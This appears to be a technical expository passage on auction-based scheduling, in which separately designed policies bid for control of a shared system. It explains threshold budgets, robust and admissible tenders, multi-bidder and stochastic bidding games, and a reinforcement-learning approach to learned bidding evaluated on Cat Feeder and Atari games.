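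The proof by Lazarus and colleagues avoids this problem with a deadline. With no steps left, the threshold is 1 everywhere except at the target. With one more step, each threshold is the average of the lowest and highest successor thresholds in the previous row. For the corridor, this gives:

| Steps left | Budget needed at A | Budget needed at B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
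| 3 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.6875 | 0.375 |
| No limit | 0.667 | 0.333 |

A tender with 0.7 at A has more than 0.6875, so it can force the robot to the target within four steps. It still bids half the difference between the successors' thresholds, but it takes them from the row with one step fewer:

1. At A, the tender bids 0.3125. The rival has only 0.3, so the robot moves to B and the tender has 0.3875 left.
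2. At B, the tender bids 0.375. The rival matches this and wins the tie, so the robot goes back to A. The tender now has 0.7625.
3. At A, the tender bids 0.25. The rival has only 0.2375, so the robot moves to B again.
4. At B, the tender bids 0.5 against a rival with 0.4875, and the robot reaches the target.

The numbers in each column fall towards the threshold that applies without a deadline, so any budget above that threshold is enough for some finite number of steps. Avni, Henzinger and Chonev also give a strategy that does not need to count steps. It adds a small part of the surplus to each bid, and adds more when the target is closer, so that the tender's budget grows slightly each time it loses a bid.

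### A run with a blue and a red tender

In the first example of *Auction-Based Scheduling*, the system starts at vertex a and can move to b or e. From b it can move to c or d, and from e to f or g, where the run ends. The blue tender has to reach c, d or g, and the red tender has to reach d or f, so only d meets both objectives.

| | At a | At b | At e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue threshold | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
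| Blue bid | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Red threshold | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Red bid | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Blue's threshold at b is 0 because both c and d are blue targets. At e, only one of the two successors is a blue target, so the threshold is 1/2, the average of 0 and 1. At a, it is 1/4, the average of the thresholds at b and e. One successor of b and one successor of e are red targets, so Red's threshold is 1/2 at b, e and a.

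The starting thresholds sum to 3/4, which leaves 1/4 to distribute as the designer likes. Suppose blue receives 0.4 and red receives 0.6.

1. **At a**, blue bids 0.25 and red bids 0, because b and e are equally good for red. Blue wins and moves to b. Blue now has 0.15 and red has 0.85.
2. **At b**, blue bids 0, because both successors are blue targets. Red bids 0.5, wins and moves to d. Blue now has 0.65 and red has 0.35.

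The run has reached d, so it meets both objectives. Neither tender used any information about the other's targets.

Now suppose another company replaces red with a new tender that bids 0.3 at a and moves to e. Blue receives the 0.3, so it now has 0.7 and the new tender has 0.3. At e, blue bids 0.5, which the new tender cannot match, and moves to g. The new tender has wasted its chance of reaching d or f, but blue still meets its objective.

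The original pair can never reach e. Each tender's budget always exceeds its current threshold, and the two budgets always sum to 1, so the pair can only visit vertices where the thresholds sum to less than 1. At e the thresholds sum to exactly 1, and no path from e meets both objectives. The budgets keep the system on paths that can still meet both objectives, although neither tender checks for this.

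### Why fixed turns can fail

A simpler idea is to decide in advance which policy chooses at which vertex. Avni and colleagues let red choose at a and blue choose at b and e. Red can then miss its targets whichever move it makes, although a path to d exists. If red moves to b, blue may continue to c, which is just as good for blue as d. If red moves to e, blue continues to g.

The opposite assignment would work. If blue chooses at a and red chooses at b and e, blue moves to b to be safe, and red continues to d. The two tenders acted in the same order in the auction, where their bids determined it. To find this order in advance, somebody has to compare both objectives on the whole graph, and do so again whenever one of them changes.

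### When two tenders can guarantee both objectives

A tender is robust if it meets its objective when paired with any compatible rival, even one designed to make it fail. Avni and colleagues prove that a pair of robust tenders exists if and only if the two thresholds at the starting vertex sum to less than 1.

For one direction, suppose the thresholds are 0.3 and 0.6. The designer can give the tenders budgets of 0.35 and 0.65, each above its threshold. Each tender follows a strategy that succeeds against every possible opponent, including the other tender, so both strategies succeed on the same path.

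Conversely, suppose the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.6. No matter how the designer divides a budget of 1, at least one tender gets no more than its threshold. For example, if the first tender gets 0.45, a rival with the remaining 0.55 has a strategy that makes it fail, so the first tender is not robust.

Two companies working separately therefore need only the graph and their own objectives. Whoever combines their tenders only has to check that two numbers sum to less than 1, and repeat the check whenever a company replaces its tender.

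The difficulty of the calculation depends on the number of successors at each vertex. If every vertex has at most two, their thresholds are the only ones to average. The averages then form a system of linear equations, as they did for the corridor, that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. With more successors, the algorithm must also find which ones have the lowest and highest thresholds. If it is given a guess of these two successors for every vertex, it can check the guess quickly with a linear program.

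The general problem is in NP ∩ coNP, so every "yes" or "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. *Generalized Bidding Games* (Asadi, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) confirms that it is still an open question whether a computer can also find the answer in polynomial time.

### Four targets on a grid

Avni and colleagues demonstrate the method on a grid with obstacles, where a path may move only in permitted directions and can never return to a cell. The path must visit one blue and one red target. It always starts at cell B8, and the blue target is always G1, but the red target changes.

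| Red target | Red threshold | Blue threshold | Sum | Robust tenders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.875 | Yes |
| E5 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.75 | Yes |
| E3 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.875 | Yes |
| C3 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 1 | No |

In the first three cases, the path visits both targets. Avni and colleagues had to redesign only the red tender each time and could reuse the blue one. On many cells the two bids were equal, so a random draw decided which tender chose the move. This did no harm because each tender's budget was above its threshold.

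In the last case, the thresholds sum to exactly 1. If the designer gave each tender exactly its threshold, neither would have any surplus, and losing a tie could make one of them fail. These four examples on one grid illustrate the theorem and the reuse of a tender, but they cannot show how often thresholds sum to less than 1 in realistic problems.

When the sum is 1 or more, no pair of tenders can guarantee both objectives against every possible rival, but a path that meets both may still exist. In *Decoupled Planning*, Avni and colleagues therefore describe auction-based scheduling as sound but incomplete. Any pair of robust tenders it finds will meet both objectives when combined, but it may find no such pair even when a suitable path exists.

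### Why any budget is enough for repeated visits

The thresholds become extreme on a strongly connected graph, where a path leads from every vertex to every other. A robot moves on such a graph if it can always return to where it has been.

Suppose a tender has to reach a charger on a graph like this. Its threshold is 0 at every vertex, which we can prove by contradiction. Assume the highest threshold on the graph is γ > 0, and take a vertex where it occurs. The threshold there is the average of the lowest and highest thresholds among the vertex's successors. None of these thresholds is above γ, so they all equal γ. The same argument applies to their successors, so the threshold is γ along every path from that vertex. One of these paths leads to the charger, where the threshold is 0, which contradicts γ > 0.

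A tender can win even when it starts with little money. For example, a robot at a door can stay there or go to the charger behind the door, from which it always returns to the door. The tender has 0.1, and a rival with 0.9 tries to keep the robot outside. At the door, the tender always bids half of its money. Each time it loses, the rival pays it at least that amount, so its budget grows by at least half. After five losses, the tender has at least 0.76. The rival then has at most 0.24 and cannot beat the tender's next bid of at least 0.38.

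The tender never spends everything, so after each visit to a target it still has money to force the next one, as a Büchi objective requires. A Büchi objective with at least one target therefore has a threshold of 0 on a strongly connected graph. Any two such objectives have a pair of robust tenders, because 0 + 0 is less than 1. The designer can divide the money in any way, as long as both tenders receive some.

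However, the guarantee does not include a deadline. If the rival at the door lets the tender win at once with its bid of 0.05, the tender has only 0.05 left, and the rival can delay the next visit for up to seven steps instead of five. If the rival does the same again, the following delay can last nine steps. Avni, Henzinger and Chonev prove that if the graph has a cycle without a target, a rival with any money at all can force the system round it any number of times before the next visit. A robot that has to return to its charger before the battery runs out therefore needs a stronger objective than Büchi.

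### Why no budget is enough for safety

If a tender with very little money can force a visit to the charger, a rival with very little money can force a visit to an unsafe vertex, and one such visit violates a safety objective. A safety objective therefore has a threshold of 1 on a strongly connected graph with at least one unsafe vertex, so the tender fails whatever its budget.

Every parity objective has a threshold of 0 or 1 on such a graph. Either bidder can force infinitely many visits to the vertices with the highest colour, so the threshold is 0 if that colour is even and 1 if it is odd.

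| Objective on a strongly connected graph | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Reachability, with at least one target | 0 |
| Büchi, with at least one target | 0 |
| Co-Büchi, with at least one bad vertex | 1 |
| Safety, with at least one unsafe vertex | 1 |

*Decoupled Planning* states that auction-based scheduling cannot handle most pairs of co-Büchi objectives. A co-Büchi objective fails because the rival policy can always use its budget to force another visit to a bad vertex.

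The result for safety may seem too pessimistic. Suppose two policies share a robot and both must keep it off the same wet patch of floor. Neither would steer towards the patch, so the robot would be safe in practice. Yet both thresholds are 1, because each tender must keep the robot safe even against a rival that spends its budget on reaching the patch. Assuming a less hostile rival can avoid this, and so can letting the policies share information about which actions are safe.

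Other graphs have regions that a path can enter but never leave, such as the two ends of the corridor. Every path eventually settles in one such region, and within it the thresholds are again 0 or 1. The threshold outside is the budget the tender needs to reach a region where its threshold is 0. Suppose a room with a charger replaces the dead end of the corridor, and a room with both a charger and a gate replaces the target. The robot can move around freely inside each room but can't leave it. A tender that has to visit a charger infinitely often has a threshold of 0 at A, since both rooms have one. A tender that has to visit the gate infinitely often has a threshold of 2/3 at A, so the two can still be combined.

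### Giving some vertices a fixed owner

Asadi and colleagues combine bidding with fixed turns. The tenders bid as before at some vertices, while at others one tender always chooses and nobody pays. At a vertex without bidding, a tender's threshold is the lowest of its thresholds at the successors if it chooses, or the highest if its rival does, instead of the average.

This can make a safety objective possible. In one of the paper's examples, the system starts at a vertex from which one move leads to a safe vertex and the other towards an unsafe one. If the tender for safety owns the safe vertex, it can keep the system there forever. It then has to win only the first auction, so its threshold is 1/2. If every vertex were up for auction, its threshold would be 1.

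Applying the rule to the example with blue and red shows that the choice of owner matters. With bidding at every vertex, the thresholds summed to 3/4. If red owns b and e, red's threshold at a falls to 0 and blue's rises to 1/2, so the sum falls to 1/2. If blue owns them, blue's threshold falls to 0 but red's rises to 1, so the sum is 1 and there is no pair of robust tenders.

Asadi and colleagues also ask whether a designer can bring a tender's threshold below a given level by giving it at most n vertices. They show that this problem is NP-complete but report that a standard optimisation method solves it efficiently in practice. The designers must also agree on who owns which vertex, so they can no longer work entirely independently.

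## Assumptions about rival bidders, and auctions with more bidders or chance

A robust tender must succeed even against a rival that ruins its own objective to do harm. If designers can rule out such rivals, they can sometimes combine objectives whose thresholds are too high for robust tenders.

### Rivals that protect their own objective

Avni and colleagues show this in *Auction-Based Scheduling* by slightly changing the example with the blue and red tenders. The graph is the same, with moves from a to b or e, from b to c or d, and from e to f or g. Red still has to reach d or f, but blue now has to reach d or g, and c is no longer one of its targets.

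When only one blue target is left among the successors of b, blue's threshold at a rises from 1/4 to 1/2, the same as red's. The two thresholds now sum to 1, so no pair of robust tenders exists, even though the path through b to d meets both objectives.

The move from b to c causes the problem. Blue's threshold allows for a red tender that makes this move, and red's allows for a blue tender that does. But no path leads from c to any target, so a tender that moves there also gives up its own objective. If each designer assumes that the rival never does this, the edge from b to c disappears:

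| | At b | At e | At a | Sum of both at a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each tender's threshold, any rival | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Each tender's threshold, without the edge to c | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

With a budget of 0.5 each, both tenders bid 1/4 at a, and both would move to b. The path continues to d whichever tender wins the tie.

Avni and colleagues make the assumption precise with the idea of admissibility from game theory. One tender dominates another with the same budget if two conditions hold:

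1. It meets the objective with every compatible rival with which the other tender meets it.
2. There is at least one compatible rival with which it meets the objective and the other tender does not.

A tender is admissible if no other tender dominates it. A tender that moves from b to c is inadmissible, because one that moves to d instead never does worse and does better against a rival that bids 0 at b.

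An admissible-winning tender is admissible and meets its objective with every compatible admissible rival. To find such tenders for reachability objectives, a designer deletes every vertex with no path to a target of either tender, then computes robust tenders on the remaining graph. A vertex that rules out only one objective has to stay, because an admissible tender for the other objective may move there.

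### Why it matters how many successors a vertex has

Avni and colleagues prove that if some path meets both reachability objectives and every vertex has at most two successors, then a compatible pair of admissible-winning tenders exists, and an algorithm can compute it in polynomial time.

This follows from the sum of the two thresholds. We can assume that every target is an endpoint, because a designer can always enlarge the graph to record which targets the path has visited. After the deletions, every endpoint is a target of at least one tender. The two thresholds sum to 0 at a shared target and to 1 at a target of only one tender. At a vertex with two successors, each tender's threshold is the average of its thresholds at the successors, so the sum of the two thresholds is also the average of the successors' sums. The sum therefore never exceeds 1, and it is below 1 at any vertex from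 which a path leads to a shared target.

The sum is 1 minus the probability that a random walk on the reduced graph ends at a shared target. In the example, a random walk starting at a reaches d half the time, so the thresholds sum to 1/2.

This argument fails with three successors, because a threshold depends only on the best and worst of them. In another example from the paper, b leads to c, d and f. Blue has to reach c, d or g, and red has to reach d or f. The worst successor of b is f for blue and c for red, so both thresholds are 1/2 and their sum is 1, even though d meets both objectives. No path from e meets both objectives, so the thresholds at e sum to at least 1, and so do those at a. Deleting hopeless vertices does not help, because c meets blue's objective and f meets red's.

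For graphs with more than two successors, a designer can run the same algorithm and use any pair of tenders it finds. Avni and colleagues leave open whether the algorithm always finds a pair when one exists.

Büchi objectives can fail even with two successors. For example, suppose a robot moves along a corridor of four cells, a, b, c and d, in that order. From b and c, it can move one cell left or right, but it can never leave a or d. Blue must visit a or c infinitely often, and red must visit b or d infinitely often. Moving back and forth between b and c forever would meet both objectives.

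But blue can also succeed by pushing the robot into a, and red by pushing it into d. Neither move defeats the objective of the tender that makes it, so assuming that rivals are admissible does not rule out either move. At b, blue's threshold is 1/3 and red's is 2/3, which sum to 1. For graphs with at most two successors per vertex, Avni and colleagues prove that admissible-winning tenders exist for two Büchi objectives exactly when the path can settle in a region that contains targets of both. The corridor has no such region, because a path can be trapped only at a or d.

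### Contracts between tenders

Designers can also agree on explicit rules for how their tenders behave, which Avni and colleagues call assume-guarantee synthesis. In the example where b leads to c, d and f, the blue tender must never move to c, and the red tender must never move to f. Each has to follow its rule as long as the other does. At b there is no evidence that either rule has been broken, so whichever tender wins there has to move to d. Both tenders therefore choose to move from a to b, and the path meets both objectives.

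A designer computes such tenders by first reducing the graph to the paths that keep both promises. Each tender then needs a strategy that meets its own objective and keeps its promise on the reduced graph. If the two thresholds at the start sum to less than 1, the tenders work together.

This method can miss solutions because it requires a tender to keep its promise even after the rival has broken its own. Avni and colleagues would prefer to release the tender from its promise at that point, but nobody knows how to compute bidding strategies for such conditional promises. Both tenders choose from the same moves, so deleting a move to restrict one tender also removes it from the other's options.

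A contract can solve the wet patch problem, where two policies both had the objective of keeping their robot off the same spot but each had a threshold of 1. If the contract requires both policies to avoid the patch, the patch disappears from the graph, and the threshold for staying off it falls to 0.

However, every assumption about the rival makes the tenders less independent. Designing a robust tender requires only the graph and one objective, but designing an admissible-winning tender also requires knowing which moves the rival's objective makes unreasonable. In the first example of this section, the blue tender remains valid if g becomes an additional red target. But if c becomes a red target, red may have a reason to move there, and blue's threshold at a returns from 1/4 to 1/2. The two objectives are still compatible because red's threshold remains 1/4, but the designer has to recompute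 the blue tender.

A contract requires even more coordination, because someone who knows both objectives has to write it. If the contract allows every path, the tenders have to be robust. If each tender promises to meet the other's objective, the tenders cooperate fully. A company that replaces one tender also has to accept the existing contract or negotiate a new one. For example, if blue's only target became f, the new contract would have to omit the promise never to go there.

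### Three or more bidders

All these results are for two tenders. Avni and Murra allow any number of bidders but require budgets and bids to be whole numbers of coins. The highest bidder chooses the next vertex and divides its bid equally among the others. At each vertex, one fixed ranking of the bidders breaks ties, and another determines who receives any leftover coins.

With more than two bidders, a designer computes each policy as if all the others had formed a coalition against it. Knowing the policy's own share of the money is enough with two bidders, but here the distribution of money within the coalition also matters.

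In one of the paper's examples, there are three bidders and 11 coins. Bidder 1 has 3 coins and has to win at least one of two auctions. It is assumed to win ties.

- **The rivals have 4 coins each.** Bidder 2 bids 4 and wins, which gives 2 coins each to bidders 1 and 3. Bidder 1 now has 5 and bidder 3 has 6, so bidder 3 wins the second auction.
- **One rival has 8 coins and the other has none.** If bidder 2 wins with a bid of 4, it has 4 left, bidder 1 has 5 and bidder 3 has 2. Bidder 1 wins the second auction.

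Bidder 1 has 3 coins in both cases, so no threshold on its number of coins can separate success from failure. Avni and Murra report that a similar example, in which bids can be any size, had discouraged research on auctions with more than two bidders.

The game is still provably determined, meaning that for any starting vertex and distribution of coins, either a policy can guarantee its objective against the coalition or the coalition can stop it. This holds for all ω-regular objectives, but it depends on ties being decided by a ranking. If instead bidder 1 wins ties against bidder 2, bidder 2 against bidder 3, and bidder 3 against bidder 1, then in some games neither side has a winning strategy.

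If every policy can win its own game from the same starting distribution, they all succeed when combined. In Avni and Murra's example, three policies start with one coin each. One must reach a vertex, and the other two must each visit a different vertex infinitely often. The first policy bids its coin, wins the tie and moves to its target. After that, the rules for ties and leftover coins prevent either of the other two from holding the system at its target forever.

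They also prove that every such game has a Nash equilibrium in which no policy randomises, even if the policies cannot all succeed. A policy that can guarantee its objective does so. Otherwise it makes the highest bid that would put it in a winning position if it won the auction. If one policy deviates from its strategy, all the others cooperate to make it fail. This threat keeps the policies in equilibrium, but separately built policies would have to know one another's strategies to carry it out.

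More bidders also make the calculation much harder. Deciding who wins is in NP ∩ coNP with two bidders, even with a very large number of coins, but it is PSPACE-hard with more bidders, even with a small number of coins. The proof of hardness uses large coalitions on both sides, so it does not cover the case where one policy plays against all the others.

A computer can solve the game by listing every combination of a vertex and a distribution of coins. Three bidders can share 11 coins in 78 ways, while ten bidders can share 100 coins in about 4 trillion ways. Composing the policies also requires finding a distribution from which every policy wins. With two tenders, this only required adding two thresholds, but Avni and Murra leave the general problem open. They also still assume an environment without chance.

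### What a coin toss has to do with an auction

Asadi and colleagues extend the link between thresholds and coin tosses to two-bidder games in which some vertices have a fixed owner.

If an auction vertex has two successors, a coin toss that picks one of them replaces the auction. The owners still choose at their own vertices. With perfect play on both sides, the threshold is again 1 minus the tender's probability of success. For instance, the safety tender that had to win one auction to reach its own safe vertex now gets there half the time, so its threshold is still 1/2.

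An auction for the right to choose among more than two successors is equivalent to an auction with two outcomes. One outcome leads to a vertex where the tender chooses among the original successors, and the other to a vertex where the rival does. A coin toss can then replace this two-way auction.

After this translation, the game is a simple stochastic game, which computer scientists have studied for decades. Asadi and colleagues apply the translation in both directions. They use it to prove that thresholds exist for all parity objectives and for objectives that require either the long-run average or the discounted sum of rewards to reach a given level. Fixed owners do not worsen the known complexity for parity and average rewards. There is no such bound for discounted sums, because the matching problem for stochastic games is unsolved.

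The coin tosses only help to calculate thresholds, and the two tenders still act in a deterministic world. The theory also still assumes an adversarial rival, which limits what a designer can achieve by repairing thresholds, that is, by giving one tender control of selected vertices. In this section's first example, both thresholds at a were 1/2. If blue owns b, its threshold at b falls to 0, but red's rises to 1, since blue might move to c just to make red fail. At a, blue's threshold is then 1/4 and red's is 3/4. The sum is still 1, and no other choice of owners for a, b and e lowers it. Only an assumption about the rival, or a contract, makes the two objectives compatible.

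### Auctions in a world with chance

*Bidding Games on Markov Decision Processes with Quantitative Reachability Objectives* (Avni, Kurečka and colleagues, 2024) studies auctions in environments that involve chance. At some vertices, two bidders compete for the next move as before. At others, the system moves at random and nobody pays. One bidder tries to maximize the probability of reaching a target, and the other tries to keep it low.

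One example is like a robot trying to get through a door that opens half the time. The tender has to win an auction before each attempt. If the door stays shut, the robot is back where it started. If the tender loses an auction, the rival sends the robot into a dead end.

Suppose the tender has 0.8 and wins ties. It bids 0.2, which is everything the rival has, and makes its first attempt to open the door. The tender now has 0.6 and the rival has 0.4. If the door stays shut, the tender can bid 0.4 for a second attempt, but that leaves it with 0.2, which is too little to outbid the rival again. Two attempts open the door with probability 0.75.

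| Tender's budget | Attempts it can force | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.5, up to 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Above 0.75, up to 0.875 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Above 0.875, up to 0.9375 | 3 | 0.875 |

The designer therefore needs to know which probability of success each budget can secure, rather than a single threshold. The boundary between the possible and impossible combinations of budget and probability is shaped like a staircase. Avni and colleagues prove that for every combination off this boundary, exactly one of the two bidders has a winning strategy.

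An algorithm approximates the boundary by working backwards from the target. At a vertex with an auction, it fixes a probability and averages the lowest and highest budgets that the successors require for that probability. At a random vertex, it fixes a budget and averages the probabilities that this budget secures at the successors, weighted by each successor's likelihood. The approximation takes exponential time in the worst case, and it is not known whether an algorithm can always decide the combinations exactly on the boundary.

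Chance also means that a tender's best move from a vertex can depend on how much money it has left, whereas without chance it can always make the same move when it wins there. In another of the paper's examples, the tender starts with slightly more than 0.75 and may reach a certain vertex with all of that money or only about 0.5. With 0.75, it can win two more auctions and reach the target for certain. With 0.5, it can win only one, so it chooses a different successor, from which it reaches the target half the time.

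The paper anticipates using these results to combine two reachability objectives but does not work this out. If each tender had enough money to guarantee its own probability of success, both guarantees would hold at once, but each would cover only its own objective. Two tenders that each succeed with probability 0.8 could fail on different runs, so the probability that both succeed on the same run might be as low as 0.6, or zero if each succeeds with probability 0.5.

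### Two policies that maximise average rewards

A patrolling robot may have to spend as much time as possible in each of two places, so each objective can be met to a greater or lesser degree. In *Analyzing the Interaction of Optimal Strategies in Mean-Payoff Bidding Games*, Almagor, Avni and Ewaied (2026) study two policies that each maximise their own average reward per step over an infinite run.

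On a strongly connected graph, a policy's budget hardly affects what it can guarantee for this kind of objective. Earlier work had shown that each policy has a value, which is an average reward it can guarantee to within an arbitrarily small error with any positive budget. Even with almost all the money, it cannot guarantee noticeably more. Suppose two advertisers bid each day to show their advertisement. By symmetry, each can secure half the days in the long run, even if one starts with only 1 per cent of the money.

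Separately built policies can therefore split the budget in any way, and each still receives at least its value. But each value is calculated as if the rival were trying to do harm. When both policies pursue only their own rewards, they may do much better, and Almagor and colleagues set out to calculate how much better.

In one example, a librarian buys at most one newspaper a week. The winner of a first auction decides whether to buy the *New York Times*. If the librarian doesn't buy it, the winner of a second auction chooses between the *Wall Street Journal* and nothing. One student, Blue, likes both papers but prefers the *Times*. Another, Orange, likes only the *Journal*, and both lose out if the librarian buys nothing. Each student's strategy guarantees only that the student's average reward will not be negative. When both students use these strategies, each averages 0.5, perhaps because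 both prefer the *Journal* to nothing in the second auction.

The bidding strategy in this example keeps a running total of its rewards and divides the possible totals into blocks of equal length. At vertex v, it bids

S(v) · z^(−β)

where S(v) is a fixed number that measures how much the next move matters, β is the number of the current block, and z is a constant above 1. A policy that has done well moves to a higher block and bids less. A policy that has fallen behind bids more.

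If both policies use the same z and the same block length, the winner at any vertex depends only on S for the two policies and the difference between their blocks. Almagor and colleagues use this to prove that the path eventually repeats forever if the graph is a tree whose branches all lead back to the root. If the gap between the running totals grows without limit, one policy eventually wins the same auctions every time, and the system keeps following a single branch. If the gap stays bounded, only finitely many situations are possible, so one must recur, and everything that follows it repeats.

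They also give an algorithm that calculates both average rewards from the repeating part. Whenever the gap stays within limits, the two averages are equal. This is a kind of fairness, but each policy's average is in its own units of reward, so equal averages need not mean that both objectives are equally well served.

Blue also meets a third student, Red, who disagrees with Blue at both auctions. The paper gives averages of 0.411 for Blue and 0.47 for Red and attributes the difference to a gap that grows without limit. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the theorem, since a path that keeps following one short branch would normally average a simple fraction.

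The analysis covers two policies in a deterministic world. For a second known type of strategy, whose bids depend on the remaining budget, Almagor and colleagues prove that the path repeats only when every round consists of a single auction. Predicting the actual rewards also requires knowing both strategies, whereas each designer can calculate a policy's guaranteed value alone.

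## Learning to bid by reinforcement learning

A designer needs a complete graph of the environment to calculate a threshold budget. The cat feeder has no such graph because its cats wander unpredictably, so Shabadi and Mallik train the local policies to bid by trial and error. These policies have no budget to save, so training subtracts a penalty for bidding from the reward.

### The auction and its charges

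At runtime, the system repeats three operations:

1. Each local policy observes the state and submits a bid between 0 and a fixed maximum β.
2. The highest bidder wins control. A random draw breaks ties.
3. The winner chooses the actions for the next τ steps, and then a new auction begins.

The winner picks a new action at every step, so it can follow a cat that changes direction. In Cat Feeder, the simulated shelter, τ is 5 and β is 6. A run of 2,000 steps therefore contains 400 auctions.

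Each penalty is ρ times the policy's bid and is subtracted from its reward. Winner-Pays penalizes only the winner and requires whole-number bids, while All-Pay penalizes every policy and allows any real-number bid up to β. Suppose ρ = 0.1, as in Cat Feeder, and two policies bid 4 and 2. The first policy's reward falls by 0.4 under either rule, while the second's falls by 0.2 under All-Pay and is unchanged under Winner-Pays.

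Under All-Pay, a policy that always makes the highest possible bid, 6, receives a penalty of 0.6 per auction. A request lasts 200 steps, or 40 auctions, so the penalties total 24 by the time the request expires, almost half the reward of 50 for feeding a cat.

In auction-based scheduling, the winner's payment went to its rival and made the rival stronger in later auctions. Here nobody receives the payment, and a policy can bid the maximum 400 times in a row if it accepts the charges. The charges affect only what the policies learn. The policies are fixed after training, so a designer could then remove the charges without changing the robot's behavior.

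### The Markov bidding game

A Markov game is a Markov decision process with several decision-makers, each with its own reward. Shabadi and Mallik turn the original problem into such a game by adding to its state. A state of their Markov bidding game is a triple (s, k, q), where s is the state of the environment, k is the policy in control and q is the number of steps until the next auction.

When q = 0, the policies bid, the winner becomes k, and q is set to τ − 1. When q is above 0, k keeps control and q falls by 1. With τ = 5, q therefore runs through 0, 4, 3, 2, 1 and back to 0. In each step, the environment responds only to the action of the policy in control. Policy i then receives

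r_i(s, a) − ρ·b_i

if it has to pay for a bid in that step, and r_i(s, a) otherwise, where a is the executed action and b_i is the policy's bid.

The game is general-sum, meaning that one policy's gain need not be another's loss. If two cats sit in the same corner, for example, one move can bring the robot closer to both. A robust tender had to prepare for a rival that acted to make it fail, whereas each policy here only has to do well against rivals that pursue their own rewards. Shabadi and Mallik prove that, under certain conditions, control in equilibrium tends to go to the policy with the most to gain from it. Their result applies to policies already in equilibrium, which training still has to find.

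### How a policy learns its bid

Shabadi and Mallik use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that adjusts a policy's probabilities directly instead of first estimating a Q-value for every action. Each policy outputs an action and a bid, and PPO trains both together.

In Cat Feeder, one round of training works as follows:

1. The policies play 256 steps in each of 4,096 parallel copies of the shelter, which produces about a million steps of experience.
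2. A second network, called the critic, estimates how much reward each policy should expect from each state. The advantage A of a decision is the amount by which its outcome beats this estimate.
3. PPO makes decisions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The third operation includes a safeguard against large changes based on a few lucky runs. Let x be the new probability of a decision divided by its old probability. PPO maximises the average of

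min( x·A, clip(x)·A )

where clip(x) keeps x between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. In Cat Feeder, ε is 0.05, so PPO has no incentive to make a good decision more than 5 per cent likelier in one round. Training lasts 400 rounds, or about 419 million steps.

For example, suppose a cat is four steps away and its request expires in five. Its policy bids 5, wins the auction and feeds the cat, for a reward of 50 minus a charge of 0.5. This is much better than missing the cat, so PPO makes a bid of 5 more likely in similar states. A bid of 2 might also have won and would have reduced the charge by 0.3. PPO can learn this too with enough experience, but 0.3 is tiny compared with 50, so the policies presumably learn when to compete for control much sooner than they learn the lowest bid that wins it.

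Rewards for feeding a cat may come many steps after the bids that made them possible. Each policy therefore also receives a small reward for getting closer to its own cat, a technique called reward shaping.

Learning is harder than in an ordinary Markov decision process because all the policies change at the same time. A bid of 3 may win most auctions early in training and few later. PPO is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in games like this one, but Shabadi and Mallik show learning curves as evidence that training converges in practice.

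### One network for all the policies

All the local policies in an experiment share the same network weights but receive different inputs. Each policy's input describes that policy's objective and summarizes all the active objectives. In Cat Feeder, the description gives one cat's position and the time left on its request. Each policy also receives its own reward. Because the weights are shared, experience with any cat improves the policy for every cat.

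Attention pooling produces the summary. A small network turns the description of each active objective into a list of 64 numbers. The pooling module then weights each list by relevance and combines them into one list of the same length. If three cats have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the summary mostly describes the first cat. The summary is as long for three cats as for fourteen, so the number of active objectives can change without changing the shape of the network.

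At runtime, each copy chooses its action and bid without seeing the others' bids, but the policies are not trained separately, because each learns to bid against copies of itself. Shabadi and Mallik warn that a policy trained against one kind of objective may not work against another.

### Scores in three environments

In Cat Feeder, a run's score is the number of requests served minus the number that expire. Eight cats move around the 30 × 30 grid during training.

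The other two environments are Atari games. In Assault, the player controls a missile launcher and faces up to three enemy ships at once. There is one local policy for each ship, which earns 10 for destroying that ship and loses 10 when the player loses a life. Firing when the launcher is too hot carries a penalty of 8. The winner of an auction keeps control for 15 steps, the maximum bid is 2, and ρ is 0.3. Air-Raid also has one policy per enemy, and the policy in control loses some of its reward when an enemy missile nearly hits the player. The policies receive object positions instead of images.

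The first version of the paper covered Cat Feeder and Assault with five random seeds (training runs that differ only in their random choices). A revision used ten seeds and added Air-Raid. The table shows average scores, with the spread across seeds where reported. "Single policy" is a monolithic policy trained with PPO, and for Cat Feeder it is the best of three variants.

| Method | Cat Feeder, 10 seeds | Cat Feeder, 5 seeds | Assault, 5 seeds |
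|---|---|---|---|
| All-Pay | 72.52 | 79.46 ± 3.68 | 668.48 ± 21.34 |
| Winner-Pays | 49.44 | 51.17 ± 4.49 | 663.92 ± 23.73 |
| Deep W-Networks | −10.27 | −2.28 ± 2.22 | 310.80 ± 159.54 |
| Single policy | −14.15 | 22.17 ± 36.34 | 430.08 ± 16.43 |

Both auctions clearly beat the other methods in Cat Feeder and Assault. In Air-Raid, their lead over the single policy is small compared with how much that policy's score varies from seed to seed, so it is weak evidence that bidding helps there.

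All-Pay performs much better than Winner-Pays in Cat Feeder, but the reason is unclear. Policies mostly bid low under All-Pay and bid high more often under Winner-Pays. As defined, All-Pay also allows real-valued bids, while Winner-Pays allows only whole numbers from 0 to 6. Eight policies limited to those whole numbers will often tie, and a random draw then decides which one gets control. Real-valued bids avoid most ties, so some of the gap could come from finer bids rather than from charging the losers.

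### Bid levels and penalties

Shabadi and Mallik also varied the auction's settings one at a time. In Cat Feeder, the policies need at least two bid levels to do well. With only one level, every auction is a tie, so the robot follows a randomly chosen policy for each interval. It performs poorly, which shows that bidding improves on random control in Cat Feeder.

In Assault, by contrast, the policies usually bid 0. Shabadi and Mallik explain that enemy ships do not expire, so it hardly matters which one the player attacks first, and random control is good enough. The auctions' large lead over the single policy must therefore come mostly from giving each target its own policy, not from the bids.

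Without a penalty for bidding, all the policies overbid and the score drops, but if the penalty is too large, they hardly bid at all. In both cases, the bids no longer show which request is urgent.

### How long the winner should keep control

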